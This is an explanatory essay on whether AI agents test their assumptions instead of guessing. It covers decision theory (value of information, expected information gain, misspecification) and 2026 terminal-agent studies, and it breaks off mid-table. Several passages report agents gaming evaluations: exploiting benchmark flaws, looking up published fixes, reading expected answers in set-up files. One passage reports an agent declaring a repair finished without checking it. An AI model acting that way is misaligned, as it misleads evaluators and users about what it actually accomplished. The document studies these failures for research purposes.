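# Can AI agents learn to respond to novel uncertainty by running experiments instead of guessing?

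## When a test is better than a guess

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions in an environment, sees the results and acts again. Agents write and run software, operate accounts and tidy up files, and each eventually meets a situation its training did not prepare it for. It can then guess, run an experiment, ask a person or abstain. Guessing means acting on an assumption that the agent could have checked but did not. An experiment is any action the agent chooses for what the outcome will reveal. The right choice depends on how likely the assumption is to be false, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much effort and risk the experiment would involve. Statisticians and philosophers had a theory of this choice long before language models existed.

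Suppose an agent is told to free disk space on a company's server and finds a large directory that looks like a disposable copy of a project stored elsewhere. The agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the directory being a disposable copy and 0.1 to it holding the only version of its files. It can guess that the directory is a copy and delete it, test this by comparing the directory with the project file by file, ask the owner, or leave the directory alone.

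An agent that responds well first notices that "this is a copy" is an assumption. It then decides whether a test is worth running, picks one, updates its probabilities on the result, and stops when no further test would be worthwhile. An important limitation of nearly all the theory is that it starts at the decision whether to test and takes the noticing for granted.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a correct deletion is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and the comparison subtracts 0.05 and always gives the right answer. If the company has no backup, a wrong deletion is worth −100, so guessing has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. An agent that checks first deletes in the nine cases out of ten where deletion is safe and does nothing in the tenth, for an expected value of 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. If the company does have a backup, a wrong deletion is worth −1, and the expected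 value of guessing rises to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Checking is still worth 0.85, because an agent that checks never makes the wrong deletion.

| Option | No backup (a wrong deletion costs 100) | Backup (a wrong deletion costs 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess: delete now | −9.1 | 0.8 |
| Check at a cost of 0.05, then act | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Check at a cost of 0.2, then act | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ask the owner at a cost of 0.3, then act | 0.6 | 0.6 |
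| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns a result before deciding than if it makes its best decision without it. With a backup, the best uninformed decision is to delete, worth 0.8, and a perfect result raises that to 0.9. The information is therefore worth 0.1, so a check is worth running if it reduces the payoff by 0.05 but not if it reduces it by 0.2. Without a backup, deleting uninformed is worth −9.1, so the best uninformed decision is to leave the directory alone, worth 0, and the same result is worth 0.9. In *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) prove the general rule for agents that can ask a question, look something up or call a tool, which is that an agent should gather information exactly when its value exceeds the loss from gathering it.

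A perfect check is better than a guess whenever the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the loss from being wrong, is larger than the loss from running the check. If running the check loses 0.05 and a wrong guess loses 100, an agent should check unless it is more than 99.95 per cent sure. The threshold falls to 95 per cent if a wrong guess loses only 1. This rule depends on the agent's probabilities matching the evidence. For example, with a backup in place, an agent that puts 0.99 on "copy" when the evidence supports only 0.9 will value the guess at 0.98 and the check at 0.94, and will skip a check that it needed.

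### Why free evidence should not hurt

If the check took no time or resources, the agent could not expect to do worse by running it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) covers the proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

The proof is short. Split the expected worth of each act into the part that comes from each possible result. Without a backup, deletion contributes 0.9 from the cases where the files match and −10 from the cases where they do not; abstaining contributes 0 and 0. An agent that decides without looking must pick one act and take both of its contributions, so the best it can do is the larger of −9.1 and 0. An agent that looks first can take the better contribution under each result, which gives 0.9 + 0. Writing f(j,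 k) for the contribution of act j under result k, the general statement is

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

and the two sides are equal only if some single act is best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare it to tax policy: a government that may choose the best tax regime for each state separately does at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country.

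The result depends on three assumptions. The test must be free, counting time and lost opportunities as well as money. The agent must know in advance that it will update correctly on the outcome and then choose the best act. And the test must not change the thing it tests. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates the last condition with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. An agent makes the same mistake if it runs a clean-up script to find out whether the script is safe, because an unsafe script would do its damage during the test.

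Ahmed and Salow have a stranger counterexample. A clock has no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and a viewer can tell the hand's position only to within one place on either side. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the viewer now leans towards "even", which is wrong. The viewer is misled in the same way wherever the hand points. If the viewer is offered two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar on odd and the other a dollar on even, looking at the clock will lead them to buy the losing bet every time. Philosophers dispute whether this describes perception correctly, but the case isolates a condition that Good's proof needs, that whoever runs a test can tell which result came out.

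### How much a test would tell

Often nobody can put a price on each outcome, or the agent is collecting knowledge for decisions that it will make later. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure for that situation in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), where the object of the experiment is knowledge and not a decision. The measure is now called expected information gain, or EIG, and it has two equivalent forms:

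EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E_y H[p(θ | y, x)]

EIG(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E_θ H[p(y | θ, x)]

Here x is the test, y is its result, and θ is the unknown, in this case what the directory is. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. In the first form, p(θ) is the prior, the probabilities the agent assigns before the test, and p(θ | y, x) is the posterior, the probabilities it will assign after seeing y. E_y is an average over the possible results, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. So the first form is the agent's current uncertainty about the directory minus the uncertainty it expects to have left after the test. The second form is the agent's uncertainty about the test's result minus the uncertainty it would still have about that result if it knew what the directory was.

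An imperfect test shows that the two forms give the same result. Suppose people always label copies "backup", but also put that label on the only version of something one time in five. The test is to read the label, which reduces the agent's uncertainty about the directory from 0.469 bits to 0.139 on average, a gain of 0.33 bits. The other form starts with the agent's uncertainty about the label, which is 0.402 bits, and subtracts the 0.072 bits that would remain if the agent knew what the directory was, which also gives 0.33.

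The number of bits a test yields can be a poor guide to its value. The perfect comparison yields 0.47 bits whether or not there is a backup, because bits depend only on probabilities, yet it is worth 0.9 in one version of the problem and 0.1 in the other. Reading the label is worth 0.08 with a backup in place. Without one it is worth nothing, because even a "backup" label leaves a 2 per cent chance of a loss of 100, so the agent abstains whichever label it finds. Dutta and colleagues prove that bits and value coincide when the agent's final act is to state its probabilities and a logarithmic rule scores them, which is not the case when the agent is deciding whether to delete files.

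Bayesian experimental design means choosing the experiment with the highest expected information gain, or the highest value, under a stated probability model. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth et al., 2023) treats active learning as a special case. In active learning, a program that is learning to classify examples chooses which ones a person should label next, usually from a large unlabelled pool, so that it can learn as much as possible from few labels. The program usually scores each example by how much information its label would give about the parameters of its model. The paper cites recent work that criticises this score because people want the program to predict well, and some information about its parameters does not affect its predictions.

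The second form of the EIG also separates uncertainty that data can remove (epistemic) from uncertainty that it cannot (aleatoric). *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of Twenty Questions in which a model must identify a man born in the twentieth century. "Is this person European?" splits the candidates almost evenly, and the answer is clear for most of them. In the paper's illustrative figures, the uncertainty about the answer is 0.97 bits, and only 0.17 would remain if the model knew who the person was, so the expected gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is nearly as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 of that would remain even if the model knew who the person was, so the expected gain is 0.01. An agent that asks whatever it is least able to predict will waste its turns on questions like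 the second.

### One test at a time, or several

The formulas above score a single test. An agent with several tests to run can pick the best one, update, and pick again, and most practical systems have worked this way. Rainforth and colleagues call this method greedy because it ignores how one test affects what later tests can reveal. For example, logging in to an archive server gives the agent no information about the directory, so the login scores 0 bits. A greedy agent therefore never reads the archive's records, even though they might resolve all its uncertainty about the directory. The better objective is the total information expected from the whole sequence of tests, which equals the sum of the expected gains at each step under a given plan.

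Finding the plan that maximises this total takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sequences of tests and results grows very fast. When the hypotheses and questions fit in a finite table, Dutta and colleagues compute the best strategy exactly and count how many extra questions other strategies use. For larger problems, Rainforth and colleagues describe methods that train a neural network in advance, on simulated experiments, to choose the next test directly from the results so far. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, and reward each question partly for the information that later questions provide.

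### When the truth is not on the list

The calculations so far used only two hypotheses. Suppose neither is true, and the directory and the project are two names for the same storage, so emptying one empties the other. The comparison will necessarily find every file in both places. The agent will then raise its probability for "copy" from 0.9 to 1 and delete the company's project, even though the test was perfect according to the theory.

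The agent could have exposed the error with another command, one that asks the operating system whether the two paths lead to the same storage. However, both hypotheses on its list predict with certainty that the answer is "no", so the result has no entropy and the expected information gain is 0 bits. The value of information is also 0, and by the agent's own calculation the query is not worth running, however little effort it takes. This is the central difficulty with novelty, meaning a feature of the situation that makes false an assumption on which the agent's usual strategy relies. Every hypothesis on the list tends to share that assumption.

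Statisticians call the general condition misspecification, which *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) defines as there being no value of θ that makes the assumed model match the process that generates the data. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EIG is especially fragile under misspecification because its calculation uses the model twice, once to predict the results and once to update on them. Rainforth and colleagues add that the model also determines which data the experimenter collects, so the process can get stuck on near-identical queries. Their extreme case is fitting a straight line. The most informative places to measure a line are always the two ends of the range, whatever the prior, so the experimenter never measures the middle, even if the relationship is really a curve.

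Choudhury and colleagues found that the hypotheses a language model produces cluster heavily on a few possibilities, even with careful prompting. A person can write the list of hypotheses instead, but the score then covers only that list. Kriz and colleagues note this limitation in their own training reward.

Good's reassurance also fails when an agent is unaware of some possibilities. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that information can then have negative value, even if the agent's probabilities for all the other possibilities are correct. Quiggin (2016), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, defines the value of becoming aware of a missing possibility, and proves that this and the value of information add up to a constant. So the more an agent stands to gain from discovering what it has left out, the less it stands to gain from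 further tests of what it has already thought of.

The agent can check whether its model fits by comparing each result with what its hypotheses predicted. If all of them made the result very improbable, that is a sign that the model is missing something. This check catches an error only if the error produces a surprising result. "Every file matches" had a probability of 0.9, so it would not raise suspicion. Tests that distinguish between the hypotheses on the list may also be bad at showing that the whole list is wrong. For example, measurements at the two ends of a range will fit some straight line, whatever happens in between.

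The survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) presents adding hypotheses as the natural remedy, and it works in the example. Suppose 0.01 of probability moves from "copy" to "same storage", and the storage query also reduces the payoff by 0.05. The query now provides only 0.08 bits of information, but without a backup the agent needs it to justify deletion. Matching files are no longer enough, because a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 outweighs the gain, and the storage query alone is not enough either. An agent that compares the files and then runs the storage query can safely delete in 89 cases out of 100, with an expected net payoff of about 0.8. A one-step planner would run neither test, because neither improves the expected payoff on its own.

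But somebody has to think of the extra hypothesis first. Lindley did not see this as much of a problem. In a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a blog post about the statistician George Barnard, he held that a posterior only compares the hypotheses suggested so far, and that if a brilliant new one turns up tomorrow, "well of course we bring it in." That is reasonable for a science that can wait, but it is little help to an agent about to delete something today. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, include a catch-all hypothesis from the start, roughly "something not on this list", and carve new theories out of it as people propose them. But Barnard's point in the earlier discussion still applies. He wanted hypotheses definite enough to give probabilities for the data, and "something else" gives none, so nobody can compute how informative a test of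 it would be. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) adds that the catch-all scheme loses the usual guarantee that beliefs will converge on the true hypothesis, and modifies the scheme to keep a version of that guarantee.

A third approach allows for errors in the model without specifying what they are. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat experimental design as a game against an opponent who distorts the model, within a fixed limit, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. Their solution replaces the EIG with a more cautious measure, governed by a number α between 0 and 1. The experimenter also raises the likelihood of the data to the power α before multiplying it by the prior, so each result moves beliefs less. As α approaches 1, the method becomes the ordinary one. In 10,000 simulated trials comparing two variants of a product, with data more erratic than the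 model assumed, the typical error of the estimates fell from 0.106 under the ordinary method to 0.071 with α set to 0.115. When the task was to fit a straight line, the error fell only slightly, from 0.257 to 0.247.

This method has fairly severe limits. The experimenter has to choose α by judgement because there are no data yet. Too large a budget makes the designs over-cautious, and an opponent with an unlimited budget can always reduce the gain to zero. A worse problem for novelty is that the robust measure never exceeds the ordinary EIG, so a test that scored 0 bits before still scores 0. The opponent can make outliers more common or noise heavier, but it cannot give any probability to a result that the original model ruled out, so the query about shared storage stays at the bottom of the ranking.

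A detector could warn the agent when an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Such a warning may be useful, but it does not establish whether the agent's assumptions are true. A directory named in a language that the model has hardly seen may still be a harmless copy. The shared storage has an ordinary name, files and listing, yet the assumption about it is false. A detector also checks only what the agent has already received, and the evidence that an assumption is false may not exist until the agent runs the right command. Even a correct warning does not identify the failed assumption, which the agent needs to know before it can choose a test. To notice a failed assumption, the agent has to compare what its plan requires to be true with what it has observed.

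## Noticing a changed environment: two experiments with software agents

Two experiments published in 2026 test whether software agents make that comparison. In one, researchers altered an agent's working environment so that its usual method would fail. In the other, they left a complete solution to the task where the agent was likely to find it, and recorded whether the agent opened it. In both, the agents worked in a terminal, typing commands and reading the text that came back.

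### Breaking an assumption on purpose

Most changes to a computer make no difference to a given task, and many of the others make the task impossible. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces AGNI, a pipeline that searches for changes that affect a task but leave it solvable. It starts from tasks that each have an instruction, an environment and a script that grades the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempts each task eight times, and AGNI drops any task the model never solves. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind the successful ones. For example, an attempt may have depended on being able to save its output in the directory /workspace, although the instruction never said that the directory was writable. AGNI makes the directory read-only, keeps the instruction and the standard for success the same, and writes a new reference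 solution that works despite the change.

The altered task must then pass several checks. The new reference solution has to succeed, which shows that the task is still solvable, and the old one has to fail, which shows that the change matters. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight more times, with no warning about the change, and must succeed at least once. A model then reads those attempts, and AGNI discards the task if any run succeeded without really adapting or tried to cheat the grading script. The change is in place before the agent starts, so the agent does not face a rule that changes partway through a task.

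In one of the altered tasks, the agent must count the lines in some log files that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI re-saved the files in a different text encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary text search finds nothing. One run by the small model GPT-5.4-mini and one by the stronger GPT-5.5 both treated the zero counts as suspicious. The GPT-5.4-mini run looked at the raw bytes, decoded the files and reported the right counts. The GPT-5.5 run repeated the same kind of search and concluded that the words were not there. Only looking at the bytes was an informative experiment, because a repeated search would return zero whether the words were missing or just stored differently.

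Singh and colleagues measure success by pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. They compare it across three versions of each task: the original, the altered one, and a "disclosed" one, in which the instruction describes the change but not how to deal with it.

adaptation gap = P(original) − P(altered)

recovery fraction = [P(disclosed) − P(altered)] / [P(original) − P(altered)]

If an agent solves 80 per cent of the original tasks, 50 per cent of the altered ones and 70 per cent of the disclosed ones, its adaptation gap is 30 points and its recovery fraction is two thirds.

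Seven models attempted each task five times. Their average pass@1 fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent on 140 tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals, from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent on 118 tasks from TB-Lite, and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent on 87 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. Because AGNI discards every change that turns out to be harmless, these figures show how agents perform when a change breaks their method, not how often they would fail after an ordinary software update. A model that judged the realism of the changes AGNI keeps gave 72 per cent of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could arise in practice.

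| Model (Endless Terminals tasks) | Original, % | Altered, % | Gap, points | Altered runs that retry a failed method, % | Altered runs that stop straight after a failed or partial step, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 15.2 | 20 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12 |
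| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 27.8 | 21 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 40.7 | 16 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 28.1 | 31 |

A model's score on the original tasks does not reliably predict how well it adapts. GPT-5.4-mini beats Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the originals but falls more than 12 points behind both on the altered versions. The order of GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reverses. GPT-5.5's results may be inflated, since AGNI kept only altered tasks that GPT-5.5 had already solved at least once. Even so, Kimi-2.6 scored slightly higher on the altered tasks.

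More reasoning before each action helped some models. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased success on altered tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and from 22.2 to 35.3 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and scored about four percentage points lower at high effort.

Telling the agents what had changed recovered 71.7 per cent of the gap on average, ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent across models. So most of the lost successes were within the agents' ability once they knew what was different. This result does not show whether the agents had missed the evidence or had seen it and failed to work out what it meant.

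### From an odd result to a new plan

Singh and colleagues divide an agent's response into four stages. An agent has *observed* a change once the terminal prints evidence of it, such as an error message or an unexpected result, whether or not the agent reacts. It has *recognised* the change once it treats that evidence as unexpected. It has *diagnosed* the change once it identifies the altered condition well enough to explain the problem and guide a response. It has *revised* its strategy once it gets past the obstacle with a different method that still does the original task. In the log-file example, both agents recognised that something was odd, but only GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed it.

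On the altered Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the change in 78.5 per cent of runs and successfully revised its approach in 77.5 per cent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 per cent for Grok-4.20. For both models, most of the drop after recognition came at the diagnosis stage, where an experiment would help.

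Two runs by GPT-OSS-120B show the difference. The task was to repair pip, which installs Python packages, and AGNI had added a setting that stops pip from searching for packages. In both runs, the model restored pip and found that it still could not install anything. In one run, the model inspected pip's configuration, removed the setting and installed a package to confirm the repair. In the other, it guessed that the package was incompatible with the installed version of Python, did not check, and declared the job finished.

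Agents also succeeded more often when they diagnosed the problem before revising their strategy. GPT-5.5 completed the task in 96 per cent of the runs in which it did this, and in 68 per cent of those in which it revised without a diagnosis. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64 and 20 per cent. Some of this difference is probably due to the tasks, because a change that is easy to diagnose is often also easy to fix.

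The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 calls for caution for two reasons. First, GPT-5.5 helped build the tasks and took the test, and a judge based on it labelled the runs. The judge also saw a description of the change and the final grade, which could have influenced its labels even though it was told not to infer the stages from them. Second, GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, while Grok-4.20 ran with reasoning switched off. Given how much extra effort helped GPT-5.4-mini, the settings may explain some of the difference.

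The 80 per cent recognition rate probably also depends on how visible the change is. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and made one of their tools fail partway through. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials with no tampering, so the true detection rate for wrong values is below 58.8 per cent. Adding an instruction to check every result made no difference. Models that reasoned before acting noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts and changed their plans more often, but did not recover more often. A model also assigned the labels in this study, but they matched labels assigned by hand in 85.9 per cent of the sample Kraishan checked.

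*AgentPerturb* (2026) examines 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model that did well in the AGNI tests. In each run, researchers had altered the inputs to a task that the model had completed with the original inputs. In 27 of the runs, the model's output never mentioned a possible problem, and in 13 the model accepted a corrupted value and carried it through to the end. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it does not give a detection rate, but it suggests that a model can cope well when a command stops working and still miss a wrong number.

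### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to see whether it would adapt better. Their main method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The last column of the table shows success on altered tasks divided by success on the originals.

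| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original, % | Altered, % | Gap, points | Altered ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 0.20 |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 | 0.20 |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 | 0.38 |
| GRPO, half the tasks altered | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 0.49 |
| GRPO, each task in both forms | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 0.49 |
| The same, labelling each action's purpose | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 | 0.59 |
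| The same, with a reward for diagnosed exploration | 53.9 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 0.47 |

Ordinary training widened the gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but the ratio stayed at about 0.20. The gap grew because the model had more successes to lose and still lost about the same share of them. Training made the model better at the tasks but, in proportion, neither better nor worse at handling a broken assumption.

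When half the training tasks were altered, success on new altered tasks rose from 11.1 to 27.6 per cent, with almost no loss on the originals. Training on the same tasks in both original and altered form gave 29.5 per cent. ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print, did nearly as well without any altered tasks, at 26.3 per cent. A model that can predict a command's normal output may more easily notice an abnormal one, although Singh and colleagues did not test that explanation.

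The next improvement came from requiring the model to label the purpose of each command as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Adding this requirement to the already trained model's instructions raised success on altered tasks from 29.5 to 32.6 per cent, and training with it from the start raised success to 37.9 per cent.

Rewarding the labels directly was less successful. One scheme, called Diagnosed Exploration, added a small bonus when the model tried new fixes after a failed command, provided that it had first labelled an action "diagnose" or "revise". The model learned to use one of those labels within two commands of a failure in 88.2 per cent of cases, up from 31.5. But the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0 to 41.2 per cent, and its success on altered tasks fell to 25.1 per cent. The bonus did not depend on whether the diagnosis was correct, so the model could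 earn it without working out what had gone wrong. Kriz and colleagues reward questions for the information they bring, so their reward does depend on what a test reveals. Two other schemes also changed the model's habits, but their success rates of 38.0 and 38.8 per cent were barely higher than with no bonus.

The larger Qwen3-14B also benefited from altered tasks, going from 24.6 to 35.5 per cent. The gains on the harder TB-Lite tasks were very small, from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent for the 8B model. AGNI produced the changes in both the training and the test tasks, so the results show that a model can learn to handle new instances of the kinds of change AGNI makes, but not yet that it will handle kinds AGNI would never produce.

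### A solution left in plain sight

The AGNI changes hinder the agent. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents also respond to a discovery that would help them. They placed a complete, correct solution in the environment of each task in three existing benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (varied command-line jobs) and SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs), the solution was a file named solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents run errands through simulated apps, the solution was available through an extra command, described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

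They count a *discovery* when a command shows the agent the file or the help text, and an *interaction* when the agent then runs any command that refers to the solution, even if only to read it. They call the missing quality "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

| Benchmark | Runs that discover the solution, % | Runs that interact with it, % | Success of gpt-oss-120b without and with the solution present, % |
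|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81 | 37–50 | 44.5 → 55.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98 | 6–17 | 45.9 → 46.9 |
| AppWorld | over 90 | 0.3–6.3 | 40.5 → 43.1 |

The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had fine-tuned on terminal tasks. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.5 per cent of runs and called the command in 0.5 per cent.

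This tests whether agents will make a very small effort to learn something valuable. It isn't strictly a test of novelty, because the agent's usual method still works. When Engländer and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to find the file and run it, its success rate on Terminal-Bench rose to 81.7 per cent. Opening the file takes one command, so the information was worth much more than the effort.

The paper's summary, that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs, is too strong for Terminal-Bench. Dividing the interaction rate by the discovery rate shows that GLM-4.7 and the fine-tuned Command A model opened the solution in about 63 per cent of the runs in which they had seen it, and gpt-oss-120b in 46 per cent. The summary is accurate for the other two benchmarks, where no model opened the solution in more than about 18 per cent of such runs.

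On SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file editor. The editor made agents less likely to open a solution they had seen, in every configuration. In one scaffold (the program that supplies a model's instructions and tools), the editor cut gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate from 16.0 to 8.4 per cent and raised the model's success rate from 12.0 to 48.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that agents with a specialised tool go straight to using it without looking around first. An agent that already has an effective method also has less need to look.

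Reasoning effort had a larger effect. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 11 per cent of runs at low effort and 37 per cent at high effort, mostly because it acted more often on what it had seen rather than because it saw more. In AppWorld the rate stayed near zero at every effort level. Telling the agent to explore and to investigate every file before starting also raised the Terminal-Bench rate, from 23 to 37 per cent, and raised success on the unmodified benchmark from 40.0 to 44.5 per cent.

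Engländer and colleagues also report that narrow fine-tuning suppresses curiosity. They trained one version of Command A on varied terminal tasks and another only on AppWorld tasks. In AppWorld, the narrowly trained version solved more tasks at the first attempt (44.2 against 34.5 per cent) but interacted with the solution in fewer runs (3.7 against 6.3 per cent). With ten attempts at each task, the broadly trained version solved more. The Terminal-Bench result is less clear. The narrowly trained version interacted less there as well, but only because it came across the file less often. Both versions opened the file in about 63 per cent of the runs in which they saw it.

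In a related result, *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) finds that agents pay less attention to the task description as fine-tuning on example runs proceeds. In many settings, they also become more likely to persist with unsuitable actions after researchers replace the task with another. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of fine-tuning meant to increase curiosity, including one that removed and restored files mid-run, but none raised the interaction rate.

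### Overlooked or off limits

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents do not register the solution as relevant. But an agent might understand what the file is and leave it alone because copying an answer looks like cheating. The instructions gave some grounds for this, since the agent was told to complete the task "all by yourself" without asking the user for help, and was told that it would be graded.

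The researchers checked whether agents avoided the solution deliberately. They had GLM-4.7 read the runs in which an agent saw the solution but did not interact with it, and sort them into five categories. It found no run in which the agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9 per cent in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. On SWE-Bench, the agent's reasoning did not mention the solution in more than 96 per cent of these runs. However, no category covered agents that thought using the solution would be cheating. On Terminal-Bench, 44.6 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's runs fell into a category for mentioning the solution and then moving on, which does not record why the agent moved on. A model's silence is also weak evidence about its reasons. Kraishan cites earlier research in which reasoning models only sometimes mentioned the hints that had influenced them.

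Other results favour inattention as the explanation. On Terminal-Bench, renaming the solution file to README.md left the interaction rate almost unchanged, at 37.5 per cent. An agent cannot tell from such an ordinary name that the file contains an answer, so scruples about cheating cannot explain why agents left it unopened. The Terminal-Bench instructions also required agents to investigate every file they found, so agents that skipped the solution were disobeying them. When Engländer and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-120b just as it discovered the solution and asked it to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant, the interaction rate rose from 37 to 53 per cent. That message did not give permission to copy an answer, although the model might have taken it as a hint.

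The cheating explanation is hardest to exclude in AppWorld. An agent can read a file and decide not to use it, but it can't call the AppWorld command without obtaining the answer. AppWorld also has the lowest interaction rates, and reasoning effort made almost no difference there.

Models often notice shortcuts and take them. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents data-analysis tasks with a flaw they could exploit to inflate their scores, and the agents did so in 57.1 per cent of runs. An explicit rule against it lowered the rate by only 6.2 points. The coding company Cursor audited benchmark runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max and found that the model looked up the published fix for a bug on the web in 57 per cent of them and searched the project's history for the fix in another 9 per cent. An audit in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, flagged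 24 of 500 successful Terminal-Bench runs for exploiting leaked information. In eight of those 24, the agent had read the expected answer in the task's set-up files.

But restraint varies between models. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes of a coding test. In 97 per cent of the episodes in which other models cheated, their reasoning showed that they had recognised the conflict between passing the test and following the specification. Inattention is the better explanation for the low scores of the models that Engländer and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench, but if a newer model like the two Claudes scored as low because it left a solution file alone, that could well be deliberate.

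An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying permission and attention independently. Some agents would be told that they may use any existing work they find, others would be told that they must produce their own, and the rest would get a neutral reminder to consider what they have observed. Permission should raise the interaction rate much more than the reminder does if agents are holding back, and about as much if they are overlooking the file.

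Researchers could also replace the solution with something equally useful that nobody would consider cheating, such as a colleague's note that the usual command deletes data on this machine. If agents ignored the note as often as they ignore the solution, that would show inattention. Any design should record reading the file and copying the answer separately, because an agent unwilling to copy the answer can still read the file.

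## Hidden rules that change without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can give up something they learned earlier in a task, which the AGNI tasks never required. Agents work out a hidden rule through trial and error, and the rule changes partway through without notice. The benchmark also compares agents that must collect all their own evidence with agents that receive some of it, which helps to show whether agents choose poor tests or misread the results.

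### One episode

Each of the 256 episodes gives the agent a job in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. In one of them, the agent is a production supervisor deciding what to do about a work order. Its four possible actions, from mildest to strongest, are to keep the current sequence, resequence the order within its line, authorise overtime, or move the order to other machines. Each case lists eight measurements, such as the hours of labour remaining and whether the line's output is rising or falling. Only three of them affect which action is best, and the agent has to find out which three.

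The agent decides 96 cases, in 12 batches of eight. Before each batch, it can run up to 16 tests. In each test, the agent makes up a case and the program returns the payoff of each of the four actions. Tests are optional and neither earn nor lose points. After each batch, the agent learns the payoffs of the actions it chose, but the program deletes the cases and choices from its history, leaving the test results. The agent therefore has to learn the rule from its own tests, though it can tell from the payoffs when its decisions are going wrong.

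The rule changes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. One of the three relevant measurements stops mattering, a previously irrelevant one takes its place, and one of the remaining two starts to have the opposite effect. In the production episode, falling output called for a stronger action at first, but after the change rising output called for one. The change alters the best action in about half of the later cases.

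Every rule belongs to one of four families and stays in the same family when it changes.

| Family | How the three measurements combine | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A weighted sum, so a high value on one can make up for a low value on another | e = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ |
| Conjunctive | Every condition must hold, so the weakest one decides | e = min mⱼ |
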